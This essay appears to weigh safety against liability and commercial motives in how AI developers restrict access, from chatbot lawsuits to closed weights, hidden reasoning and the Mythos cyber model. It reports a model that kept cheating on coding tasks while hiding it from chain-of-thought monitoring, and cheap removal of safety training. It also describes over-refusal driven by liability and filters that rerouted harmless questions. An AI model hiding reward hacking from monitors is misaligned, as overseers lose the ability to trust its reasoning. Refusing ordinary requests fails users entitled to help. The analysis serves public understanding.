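Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of these characters. Character.AI announced new protections the day she sued, and a separate model for teenagers three days after a second lawsuit. Building a separate model takes longer than three days, so the company must have begun that work earlier. The suits may have hastened the announcements, or the company may have been preparing for legal trouble it expected.

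Character.AI gave up more when it later banned minors from open-ended chat, because it had worked to attract those users. The company said that regulators' questions and news reports had influenced its decision. Two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The ban therefore clearly followed legal pressure, and it applied to the users about whom the lawsuits had raised most concern.

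A lawsuit led OpenAI to add parental controls to ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued the company over his death, and the controls came 34 days later. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It promised parental controls and later began to estimate users' ages. In November 2025, it argued in court that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and by getting round its safeguards.

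Copyright limits mainly reduce legal risk and have little to do with physical danger. Artists began suing the makers of image generators in January 2023, and that September OpenAI announced that DALL-E 3 would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, another image generator company, in June 2025. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, copyright owners at first had to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. Users filled the app with familiar cartoons, and on 3 October Sam Altman promised owners more control. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora. Videos of those characters were no more dangerous before the agreement than after it, so liability explains OpenAI's change of policy far better than safety does.

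Some of the European delays are clear evidence of a legal motive. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and nowhere else. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check. Meta's restriction on Llama 3.2 is stronger evidence because a shortage of compute can't explain it. Meta published the weights in September 2024, but its licence denied people and companies based in the European Union the versions that could interpret images. Meta had complained in July that European regulation was unpredictable. Other late European launches are harder to interpret, since a company short of chips might also start with one large market.

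X followed the law even more literally when it restricted its chatbot Grok. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. X announced that it would block such edits where they were illegal, though they harm the person in the photograph wherever the user lives. X also said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing on its platform generally, not only in those places.

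Insurers have responded by limiting what they will pay for. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers were reluctant to provide full cover. A business whose policy contains an exclusion has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes itself, which gives it a reason to restrict the agent. The effect on developers is less direct, and it is hard to name one that tightened a default because an insurer demanded it.

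### Liability as a route to safety

Critics who call a restriction a response to lawsuits usually mean that it is not really about safety. Lawyers and economists often see liability the other way round, as the means by which the law makes a company care about harm to other people. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave the idea a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

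*B < P × L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident, and *L* the loss. Suppose that each year, blocking an agent's network access by default would cost a vendor $5 million in lost sales and support and prevent 200 thefts averaging $50,000 each. The expected loss is $10 million, so the vendor ought to block access. A vendor that has to pay for the thefts will block access even if it cares only about money.

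The result changes if the vendor can pass the loss on to users. If its terms leave them with 90% of the cost, the vendor expects to pay only $1 million and saves money by leaving the network open. The moral crumple zone is therefore a problem for safety as well as fairness, because it weakens the vendor's reason to take the precaution. A new European directive on defective products, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and bars companies from escaping liability through their contracts with the people harmed. It mostly covers injury and private property, so it would not help a business whose agent had deleted its records.

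The chatbot cases are evidence that lawsuits can change what developers do. Character.AI and OpenAI had both known that teenagers used their products, and the largest changes for teenagers came after families sued. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let her product-liability claims go ahead, which gave other developers reason to think they might have to pay in similar cases. Garcia did not have to prove that Character.AI was indifferent to children, because a court can award damages without settling what a company's motive was.

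Legal liability can also have bad effects. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits may find it cheaper to add a disclaimer than to fix the product. It may avoid studying a danger because people suing it could use a frank internal report as evidence. It may also make its chatbot refuse too many requests. People harmed by a chatbot can sue, but people who were refused medical information they needed almost never can, so the threat of lawsuits pushes developers towards refusal even where an answer would do more good.

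Whether liability competes with safety thus depends on the cheapest way to reduce the legal risk. For a coding agent, that may be a sandbox, which also protects the user, or a contract clause that leaves the user no safer. The parental controls and the ban on open-ended chat plausibly protect some teenagers, but the timing of a restriction isn't evidence that it works, and a teenager whom Character.AI turns away can open another app. If a court would accept a warning or a signature in place of a real precaution, the company will probably choose the warning.

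### Harms that lawsuits reach poorly

Liability works best when an identifiable person suffers a serious loss and can show who caused it. If an assistant's slightly bad advice costs a million people $20 each, the total harm is $20 million, but each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Class actions can combine such claims, but OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers barred them. Some diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, have no obvious claimant. When a criminal uses a model for fraud, the vendor can argue that the criminal caused the loss.

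Catastrophes are difficult for the opposite reason, because the damage may far exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of an accident that would do $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify spending no more than $1 billion on prevention. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance would not solve the problem, since no insurer could pay $20 trillion either. A bad enough accident might also leave no working court to hear claims.

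Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a risk of catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In the example, the developer escapes $19 billion of expected loss. If a smaller accident of the same kind has a 10% chance, the court would have to add $190 billion in damages to make up for that. It would also have to estimate the 0.1% from very little evidence. Few judges would award $190 billion over a false tip to the police, even if it revealed the same recklessness that would cause something much worse.

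## Closed weights, hidden reasoning and competition

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most other kinds of control. It cannot cap usage, put people on a waitlist or refuse a dangerous request, because the model runs on users' hardware. Whether to publish the weights is therefore the largest access decision a developer makes. A lawsuit has made OpenAI's private correspondence about this decision public.

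### Why a developer might keep weights private

One safety argument for closed weights is that nobody can undo a release. If a developer finds that its model helps people make a pathogen, it can add a filter the same day as long as the weights are closed. Once the weights are on thousands of computers, it can only ask people to delete them.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can undo this. In 2023, researchers did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Filters that check requests before they reach the model are even easier to avoid, since they run on the developer's servers and don't come with the weights.

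How much these facts matter depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that is no better than those already public adds little danger and lets outsiders study the model or run it on private data. The safety case for restricting access is much stronger for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's weights closed whether or not the model is dangerous. A company can charge for access to a model only it can run, and competitors learn less about how it was built. Closed weights also make distillation harder, because a competitor has to buy the answers it trains on. But at Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

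Rate limits do little to stop this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might easily reach.

The scope test helps to separate the two cases, because developers withhold several things besides weights, and criminals and competitors want different ones.

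| What the developer withholds | Value to a criminal | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High if the model is dangerous, since the criminal can remove its safeguards | High: the competitor can sell the same service |
| Training methods and data | Low without a great deal of compute | High: the competitor can build a similar model sooner |
| The model's written reasoning | Some help in getting round safeguards | High: good material for distillation |

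### The 2016 email

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Elon Musk forwarded his co-founders an email arguing that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

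OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding mission. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, though it reproduced the whole email further down. TheWrap concluded that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source".

Other emails from the case support that reading. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. OpenAI could not match such pay, so it needed to offer researchers something else, and many of them like to publish.

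The email is also good evidence that OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy was sincere, at least at first. Sutskever made it in private, four years before OpenAI had a product to protect, so he can't have invented it to defend sales of GPT-3. OpenAI also didn't keep the idea entirely to itself. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed telling a fact-checker at *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though his draft did not mention recruitment.

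But the belief Sutskever held in 2016 may not have caused OpenAI's decisions in 2020 or 2023, since secrecy had also become profitable by then.

### Openness as a way to hurt competitors

By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI, whose free image generator, Stable Diffusion, had just begun competing with DALL-E 2. On 1 October Sam Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to release it soon, before Stability or another company released one. He argued that this would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (court record, quoted in Willison 2026).

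This is close to conclusive evidence of a commercial motive, but for an *open* release. It also conflicts with OpenAI's 2020 argument that keeping GPT-3 behind an API let it respond to misuse. Altman could have replied that the danger had shrunk, since BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, had been public since July. He doesn't make that argument in the passage Willison quotes, although the "extensive discussions" he mentions may have covered it.

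Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also discussed Stability in text messages that Heath (2026) reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, an article for The Verge. Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she wrote that it was not in line with her motivations to rush something out within weeks, whatever it took, because Stability was about to open-source a similar model.

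The messages are informal, and lawyers in a bitter lawsuit picked them from thousands of pages. OpenAI also didn't carry out Altman's plan at the time, and its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, didn't come out until August 2025. Still, the record is enough to show that a company can have commercial reasons to open its models as well as to restrict them, so openness isn't always meant for the public good. A company can use a free model to recruit staff, win developers or deprive a smaller competitor of investment.

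### GPT-4 and the admission about competition

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used in training, the training method, and how it had assembled the data. The GPT-4 technical report cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that month that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected it to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because it made no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI.

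A company gains little by admitting that it keeps secrets from competitors, so the admission deserves more weight than the claim about safety. OpenAI's choice of what to withhold also suggests a competitive motive. Another laboratory would want to know how many parameters GPT-4 has, but someone using it to write phishing emails would not need to. Alongside the report, OpenAI published a long account of the model's dangers, including examples of harmful answers, so it was fairly open about possible misuse while withholding details that a competitor might copy.

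The safety argument for this kind of secrecy is that publishing how a model was built would help less careful developers catch up. Keeping training data secret also has a legal advantage, because copyright owners find it harder to sue over material they can't prove the developer used.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Customers paid for the tokens in this *chain of thought* but saw only a summary of it. OpenAI named three considerations behind its decision to hide the full text: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of deception or manipulation.

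Monitoring a model's chain of thought is useful only if the model writes down what it is really considering. If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would want to train the model to keep it polite and free of dangerous information. The model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. OpenAI therefore avoided this training and hid the reasoning from customers. In March 2025 its researchers published evidence for this concern. When they penalised a model for thinking openly about cheating on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

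That result supports not training the chain of thought to look good, but it is weaker support for hiding it from everyone outside the company. OpenAI could have left the chain of thought untrained and still shown the raw text to independent researchers, or to customers who accepted that it might be unpleasant.

Later events suggest that competition influenced how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a fully visible chain of thought. Eleven days later Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI would soon show a more helpful and detailed version of the reasoning, and credited R1 for the change of mind. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said in the same discussion that showing all of it would lead competitors to distill OpenAI's models. OpenAI introduced fuller summaries on 6 February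 but continued to hide the original text.

The market had changed in those 17 days, while the risk of an unmonitored model had not. OpenAI still hid the part that would have been most useful for distillation, which is also the part its monitoring argument covers. The change in the market therefore explains the longer summaries better than it explains the remaining secrecy.

### Meta's turn from open to closed

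Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was for some years the best-known defender of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, he argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as it had on Apple's phones.

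A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and that sharing those might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

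Meta's commercial position changed more between the two statements than the evidence about danger did. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. It then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and offered researchers very high pay to rebuild its AI team. A company that spends more on a model has more to lose by giving it away. However, Zuckerberg's concern was about future systems, and publishing a weak model is consistent with withholding a strong one.

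### Claude Fable 5's limits on building AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with a restriction aimed at other AI developers. According to the original system card, as quoted by Stratechery, the model would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal workings, without telling the user. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

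The percentage is small, but the effect on the organisations concerned might not be. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened about 30% of their requests. Large laboratories presumably send far more than average, so a smaller share of their requests would have been affected. A small group that mostly trains models could have found Fable 5 unreliable for much of its work.

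Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company feared speeding up other developers' efforts to build AI as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. One section heading calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase probably comes from those terms, so it hardly amounts to admitting a commercial motive, but it does show how closely the safety restriction matched the existing commercial one.

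Anthropic abandoned its plan for secrecy after about a day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that people who rarely agree objected to the plan. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that they strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users when it had moved a request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

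Hiding the limits on AI development had no obvious safety advantage special to that field. A visible refusal can show an attacker what to rephrase, but this also applies to cybersecurity and biology, where such an attacker could do more direct harm and Anthropic still used visible limits. Hidden limits also had a serious drawback, because a researcher testing the model could have published wrong results without knowing it.

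Anthropic's explanation also became narrower. Its system card had referred to other AI developers regardless of location. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson later told The Register that the limits were meant to prevent foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to speed up their own frontier models. A classifier that looks for questions about training pipelines would block an American start-up as readily as a Chinese laboratory.

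Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). The frontier would then stand still "by definition". That holds only until another laboratory catches up, which would take less time with the best model's help, and Anthropic had said it feared that less careful developers would use the model this way. Anthropic's decision to exempt itself makes sense if it really is more careful than its competitors, but otherwise the limits slow down everyone except the company that was already ahead.

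Judged by what Anthropic gave up, the limits are weak evidence for or against a safety motive. Anthropic stopped providing full service for only 0.03% of its traffic, and much of that traffic came from companies that might have used the help to compete with it. Howard's rule, by contrast, would have deprived Anthropic of its own best research tool.

### Distillation requests and 30 days of data

Fable 5 also had a filter that redirected distillation attempts to a weaker model, as it did with some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A competitor could still collect answers, but only from the weaker model. This serves safety because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. The filter also protects the developer's commercial interests, since it applies to all distillation attempts,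 including those that would produce a harmless copy.

Businesses complained more about a new data retention rule. Anthropic had agreed with some corporate customers to keep none of their prompts or answers. But from 9 June, anyone using Fable 5 or a similarly capable model had to let Anthropic keep them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks, such as repeatedly rephrasing a forbidden prompt, are visible only across many requests. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, and Anthropic kept a permanent record of each time a reviewer opened a flagged one.

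This is a sound reason, because a developer can't count suspicious requests that it has already deleted. But businesses' stored conversations are also valuable for training, which Ben Thompson of Stratechery saw as a second motive. Anthropic had said it would not train on the data. Thompson noted that it had no safeguard against changing its mind, such as third-party storage, and he suspected that it would start using the data if few customers left over the rule.

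Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to reconcile with privacy law. In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. In September, after talking to more than 100 businesses, Anthropic announced a system that would store the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

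Thompson's prediction has therefore not come true, although he made it conditional on customers accepting the rule, and they didn't. The new design is better evidence of the company's motive. It keeps the monitoring but gives up possession of the data, which suggests that the company did not mainly want the data for training.

The temporary exemption reflects less well on Anthropic. The company had said it needed to retain data to detect certain attacks, then waived retention for eligible customers before the replacement existed. Those customers may be trustworthy, but Anthropic also said some misuse had involved stolen business credentials, and a thief using an eligible customer's credentials would get the same exemption. Anthropic still keeps data from these models for at least 30 days by default. With a competitor offering better privacy, it was willing to accept some extra risk to keep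 its largest customers.

### Thompson's argument about sincerity

Thompson argues that Anthropic has a business problem, because leading models are expensive to train and competitors soon distil them and sell something similar for less. Anthropic would therefore like to deal with users directly, collect data from real work and prevent others from copying its models. It also has a safety reason for each of these aims, and Thompson believes its staff hold those reasons sincerely. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every resulting policy is also good for business.

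He compares the company to Apple, which has long presented profitable decisions as protection for its users and has often been right. He worries that people who are sure of their good intentions may not notice when their interests are shaping their reasoning. The document test is little help with beliefs of this kind.

The argument is plausible for the limits on building AI and the distillation filter, because Anthropic would have had reason to adopt both for profit alone. It is weaker where a policy cost Anthropic business. The retention rule drove away regulated customers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5's filters were so strict at launch that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. No company gains by annoying paying customers in this way, though it might accept the annoyance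 to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. In February, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

So "every" is too strong. A weaker claim is still defensible, that Anthropic kept the restrictions that suited its business and softened the ones that hurt it. It kept its limits on competitors but made them visible, and it relaxed the retention rule within three months. Its refusal in the Pentagon dispute is the main exception. Someone defending Thompson could answer that even this refusal helped Anthropic recruit, but by that reasoning almost any sacrifice would count as self-interested.

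### The dispute over open models in July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone could download, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Technology companies responded with an open letter, dated 24 July, urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

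The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development* that they also defended distillation as a widely used technique. He counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

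Most of these companies gave up very little by signing. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their best models closed. Neither their signatures nor Anthropic's absence is good evidence of whether a company acted out of public spirit or greed.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but it would not address either of his main fears. One was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret. The other was that criminals, who would ignore a rule for legitimate businesses, would use AI for cyberattacks or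 biological weapons.

He did think open weights carried more of the second risk, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He preferred three measures to a ban: tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

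Amodei's rejection of a ban is some evidence against a commercial motive, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But two of his three proposals would also hinder those competitors. Critics told Axios that distillation was a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic was poorly placed to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Amodei objected to distillation on the grounds that an authoritarian state backed the companies doing it. That reason would not apply to a start-up in Paris or Toronto, but Anthropic's filter blocks distillation wherever the request comes from.

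In August, David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", according to Fortune (2026). Sacks expected a regulator to create long queues for model approval and handicap the United States against China.

Amodei's proposal for testing is a better basis for judging him than either man's account of his motives. He wrote that tests should determine whether open models pose an increased risk, rather than anyone deciding in advance. If a powerful open model passed such tests and Anthropic still wanted to restrict it, safety would be a poor explanation for its position.

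## Claude Mythos in 2026, judged test by test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some critics thought the company lacked the chips to serve everyone, and others thought it wanted the publicity. The case suits the six tests unusually well because Anthropic was certainly short of compute that spring, a government institute tested the model, and from June Anthropic offered one underlying model in two versions. Comparing the two versions helps to separate danger from expense as reasons for restricting access.

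### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had comparable AI. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donations of $4 million to open-source security groups.

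The controls failed on the first day, when a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In late April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) called the dispute a high-stakes confrontation over how developers may distribute their most advanced models.

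Anthropic got a larger expansion five weeks later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Each organisation had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

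Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). Fable 5 has classifiers that pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 that day for its Glasswing partners, which is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

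| Date (2026) | Change in access | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | $25/$125 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | $25/$125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | $10/$50 |
| 12 June | Both switched off after a US export-control order | – |
| 1 July | Fable 5 back worldwide, Mythos 5 back for some US organisations | $10/$50 |
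| November | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | $8/$40 (Mythos 5.2) |

### How dangerous the model was

The best independent evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises its results. Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had ever completed all 32. Mythos failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary IT systems. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack poorly defended systems on its own but would probably struggle against strong defences.

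Three successes in ten attempts are reasonably consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can often try again. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided the victim didn't notice the failures and fix the weakness.

The Glasswing partners' results support the same conclusion. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic, and Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that Mythos had found 271 new ones in the Firefox browser. Anthropic chose the partners and gave them credits, so these counts are less independent than the institute's test. Finding a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack. Still, the partners were examining their own software and had little reason to exaggerate its flaws.

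How quickly other developers would catch up matters too. Zvi cites the writer Scott Alexander, who argued that hacking ability had improved steadily rather than in a sudden leap, with scores on one test, CyBench, rising from 17% to 100% in 18 months. Zvi expected OpenAI to match Mythos within months and open models to take a year or two. Anthropic wrote in June that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months. On any of these estimates, Anthropic could at most give defenders some extra time for repairs. Glasswing was at least a plausible way to use that time, because the partners could start fixing their software while the public waited for access.

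### The publicity charge

*The Guardian* reported the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings were a way of getting publicity. Critics had said much the same of OpenAI and GPT-2. The strong version of the charge is that Anthropic invented or wildly exaggerated the model's abilities. The milder version is that the danger was real and Anthropic was happy to advertise it.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who later criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, wrote on 10 April that people were saying Anthropic had made Mythos up even though JPMorgan and many others were clearly concerned. He thought these people had decided in advance that any talk of highly capable AI was a ploy to capture regulators. JPMorgan's concern is slightly weaker evidence because the bank was a launch partner. Ball may also have been referring to an analysis by the bank's strategist Michael Cembalest, which Zvi notes relied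 only on public information.

Zvi argued more generally that AI companies now play down their private fears more often than they exaggerate them, though he allowed for exceptions, especially in recruiting and in the industry's early years. A false claim about Mythos would also have been easy to expose, since dozens of companies were using the model. He added that Anthropic would have got far more attention from releasing it than from withholding it.

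The institute's test refutes the strong version, but the milder one could still be true, because a warning can be both accurate and good for business. Zvi's last point is also less certain than he makes it sound. A public release brings customers and praise but also complaints about price, speed and mistakes, while a model that almost nobody can try keeps its reputation longer. But benefiting from the headlines doesn't show that Anthropic restricted Mythos to get them, and publicity is a poor explanation for the tedious parts of the programme, such as helping open-source volunteers check thousands of bug reports.

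### The case that Anthropic lacked the chips

Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 April Anthropic had suffered a series of outages and tightened its peak-hour limits, and that its narrow release of the larger, more expensive Mythos had added to speculation about a compute shortage. Anthropic gave a different explanation for that month's complaints about a decline in Claude Code, blaming three engineering mistakes. But people who spoke to the *Financial Times* said Anthropic was holding back a wider release of Mythos until it could serve customers reliably.

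US officials had similar doubts. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the *Journal*'s report that David Sacks and others in the government believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. New deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more. The officials feared that 70 more users would slow the government's own access to Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using. They also had security concerns, which the break-in on the first day made more reasonable.

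These officials could observe how well Mythos ran for them, but they knew Anthropic's total capacity only from what the company and its suppliers told them. They also wanted the model for the government, which gave them a reason to be pessimistic about how many others Anthropic could serve.

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the *Journal*, "Compute is not a constraint," and said the company was talking with the government about bringing more parties in. Amodei said Mythos used a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute.

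Amodei was more forthcoming about the general shortage in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. The interview also explains the "eightyfold" growth he had mentioned to developers in May. Anthropic had not grown that much, but its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would multiply about 80 times over a full year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81).

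His figures allow a rough estimate of the shortage when Mythos appeared. The tenfold yearly growth in compute that Anthropic had planned for is about 1.8-fold growth in a quarter. If Anthropic had just enough chips in January, added them steadily and saw usage rise in step with revenue, by the end of March it had:

*1.8 ÷ 3 = 60% of the capacity it needed*

Anthropic may have had some spare capacity in January, and revenue can grow faster than usage if customers move to more expensive models. But a company in roughly this position would have found it hard to offer everyone a large new model as well a week later. Amodei told Chang that more compute "might just take a month or two" to arrive.

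### Why a tiny share proves so little

Anthropic's two statements can both be true without refuting the critics' main point. Suppose the first 50 organisations used 1% of the compute that Anthropic had for customers. Adding 70 similar organisations would raise the share to 2.4%, which Anthropic could easily accommodate. At the same rate, 5,000 organisations would use all of it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools.

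The credits give a sense of the scale. At the list price:

*$100 million ÷ $125 per million tokens = 800 billion output tokens*

Shared among about 50 organisations, that is $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. They would get fewer if they spent some of the money on input, which they would have to do to have an AI read through a large codebase. If serving Mythos cost Anthropic 15% of the list price, the high estimate used for its subscriptions, the whole gift would cost the company about $15 million. That is about 0.6% of the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which makes Amodei's "tiny fraction" believable.

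A general release would have been a different matter, because existing customers would have switched to the new model. Zvi guessed that Mythos was about five times as large as the models before it and cost about five times as much to run per token. If customers had moved a fifth of their tokens from Opus to Mythos, the load on Anthropic's chips would have become:

*0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times what it was*

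An operator with 60% of the capacity it needed would then have had only 33% of it. The real increase might have been smaller, because some customers would have used fewer tokens with a better model and the higher price would have discouraged others, but new customers would have added to it.

Zvi reports that Ben Thompson's answer to the shortage was to raise the price. Anthropic could then have released Mythos to anyone willing to pay. Zvi doubted that Anthropic would do so, and thought demand would overwhelm its servers even at $25 and $125. Thompson's point still matters for Anthropic's motive, because a shortage is a reason to limit sales but not to choose buyers by how much damage a hacker could do to their software.

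### How ready the safeguards were

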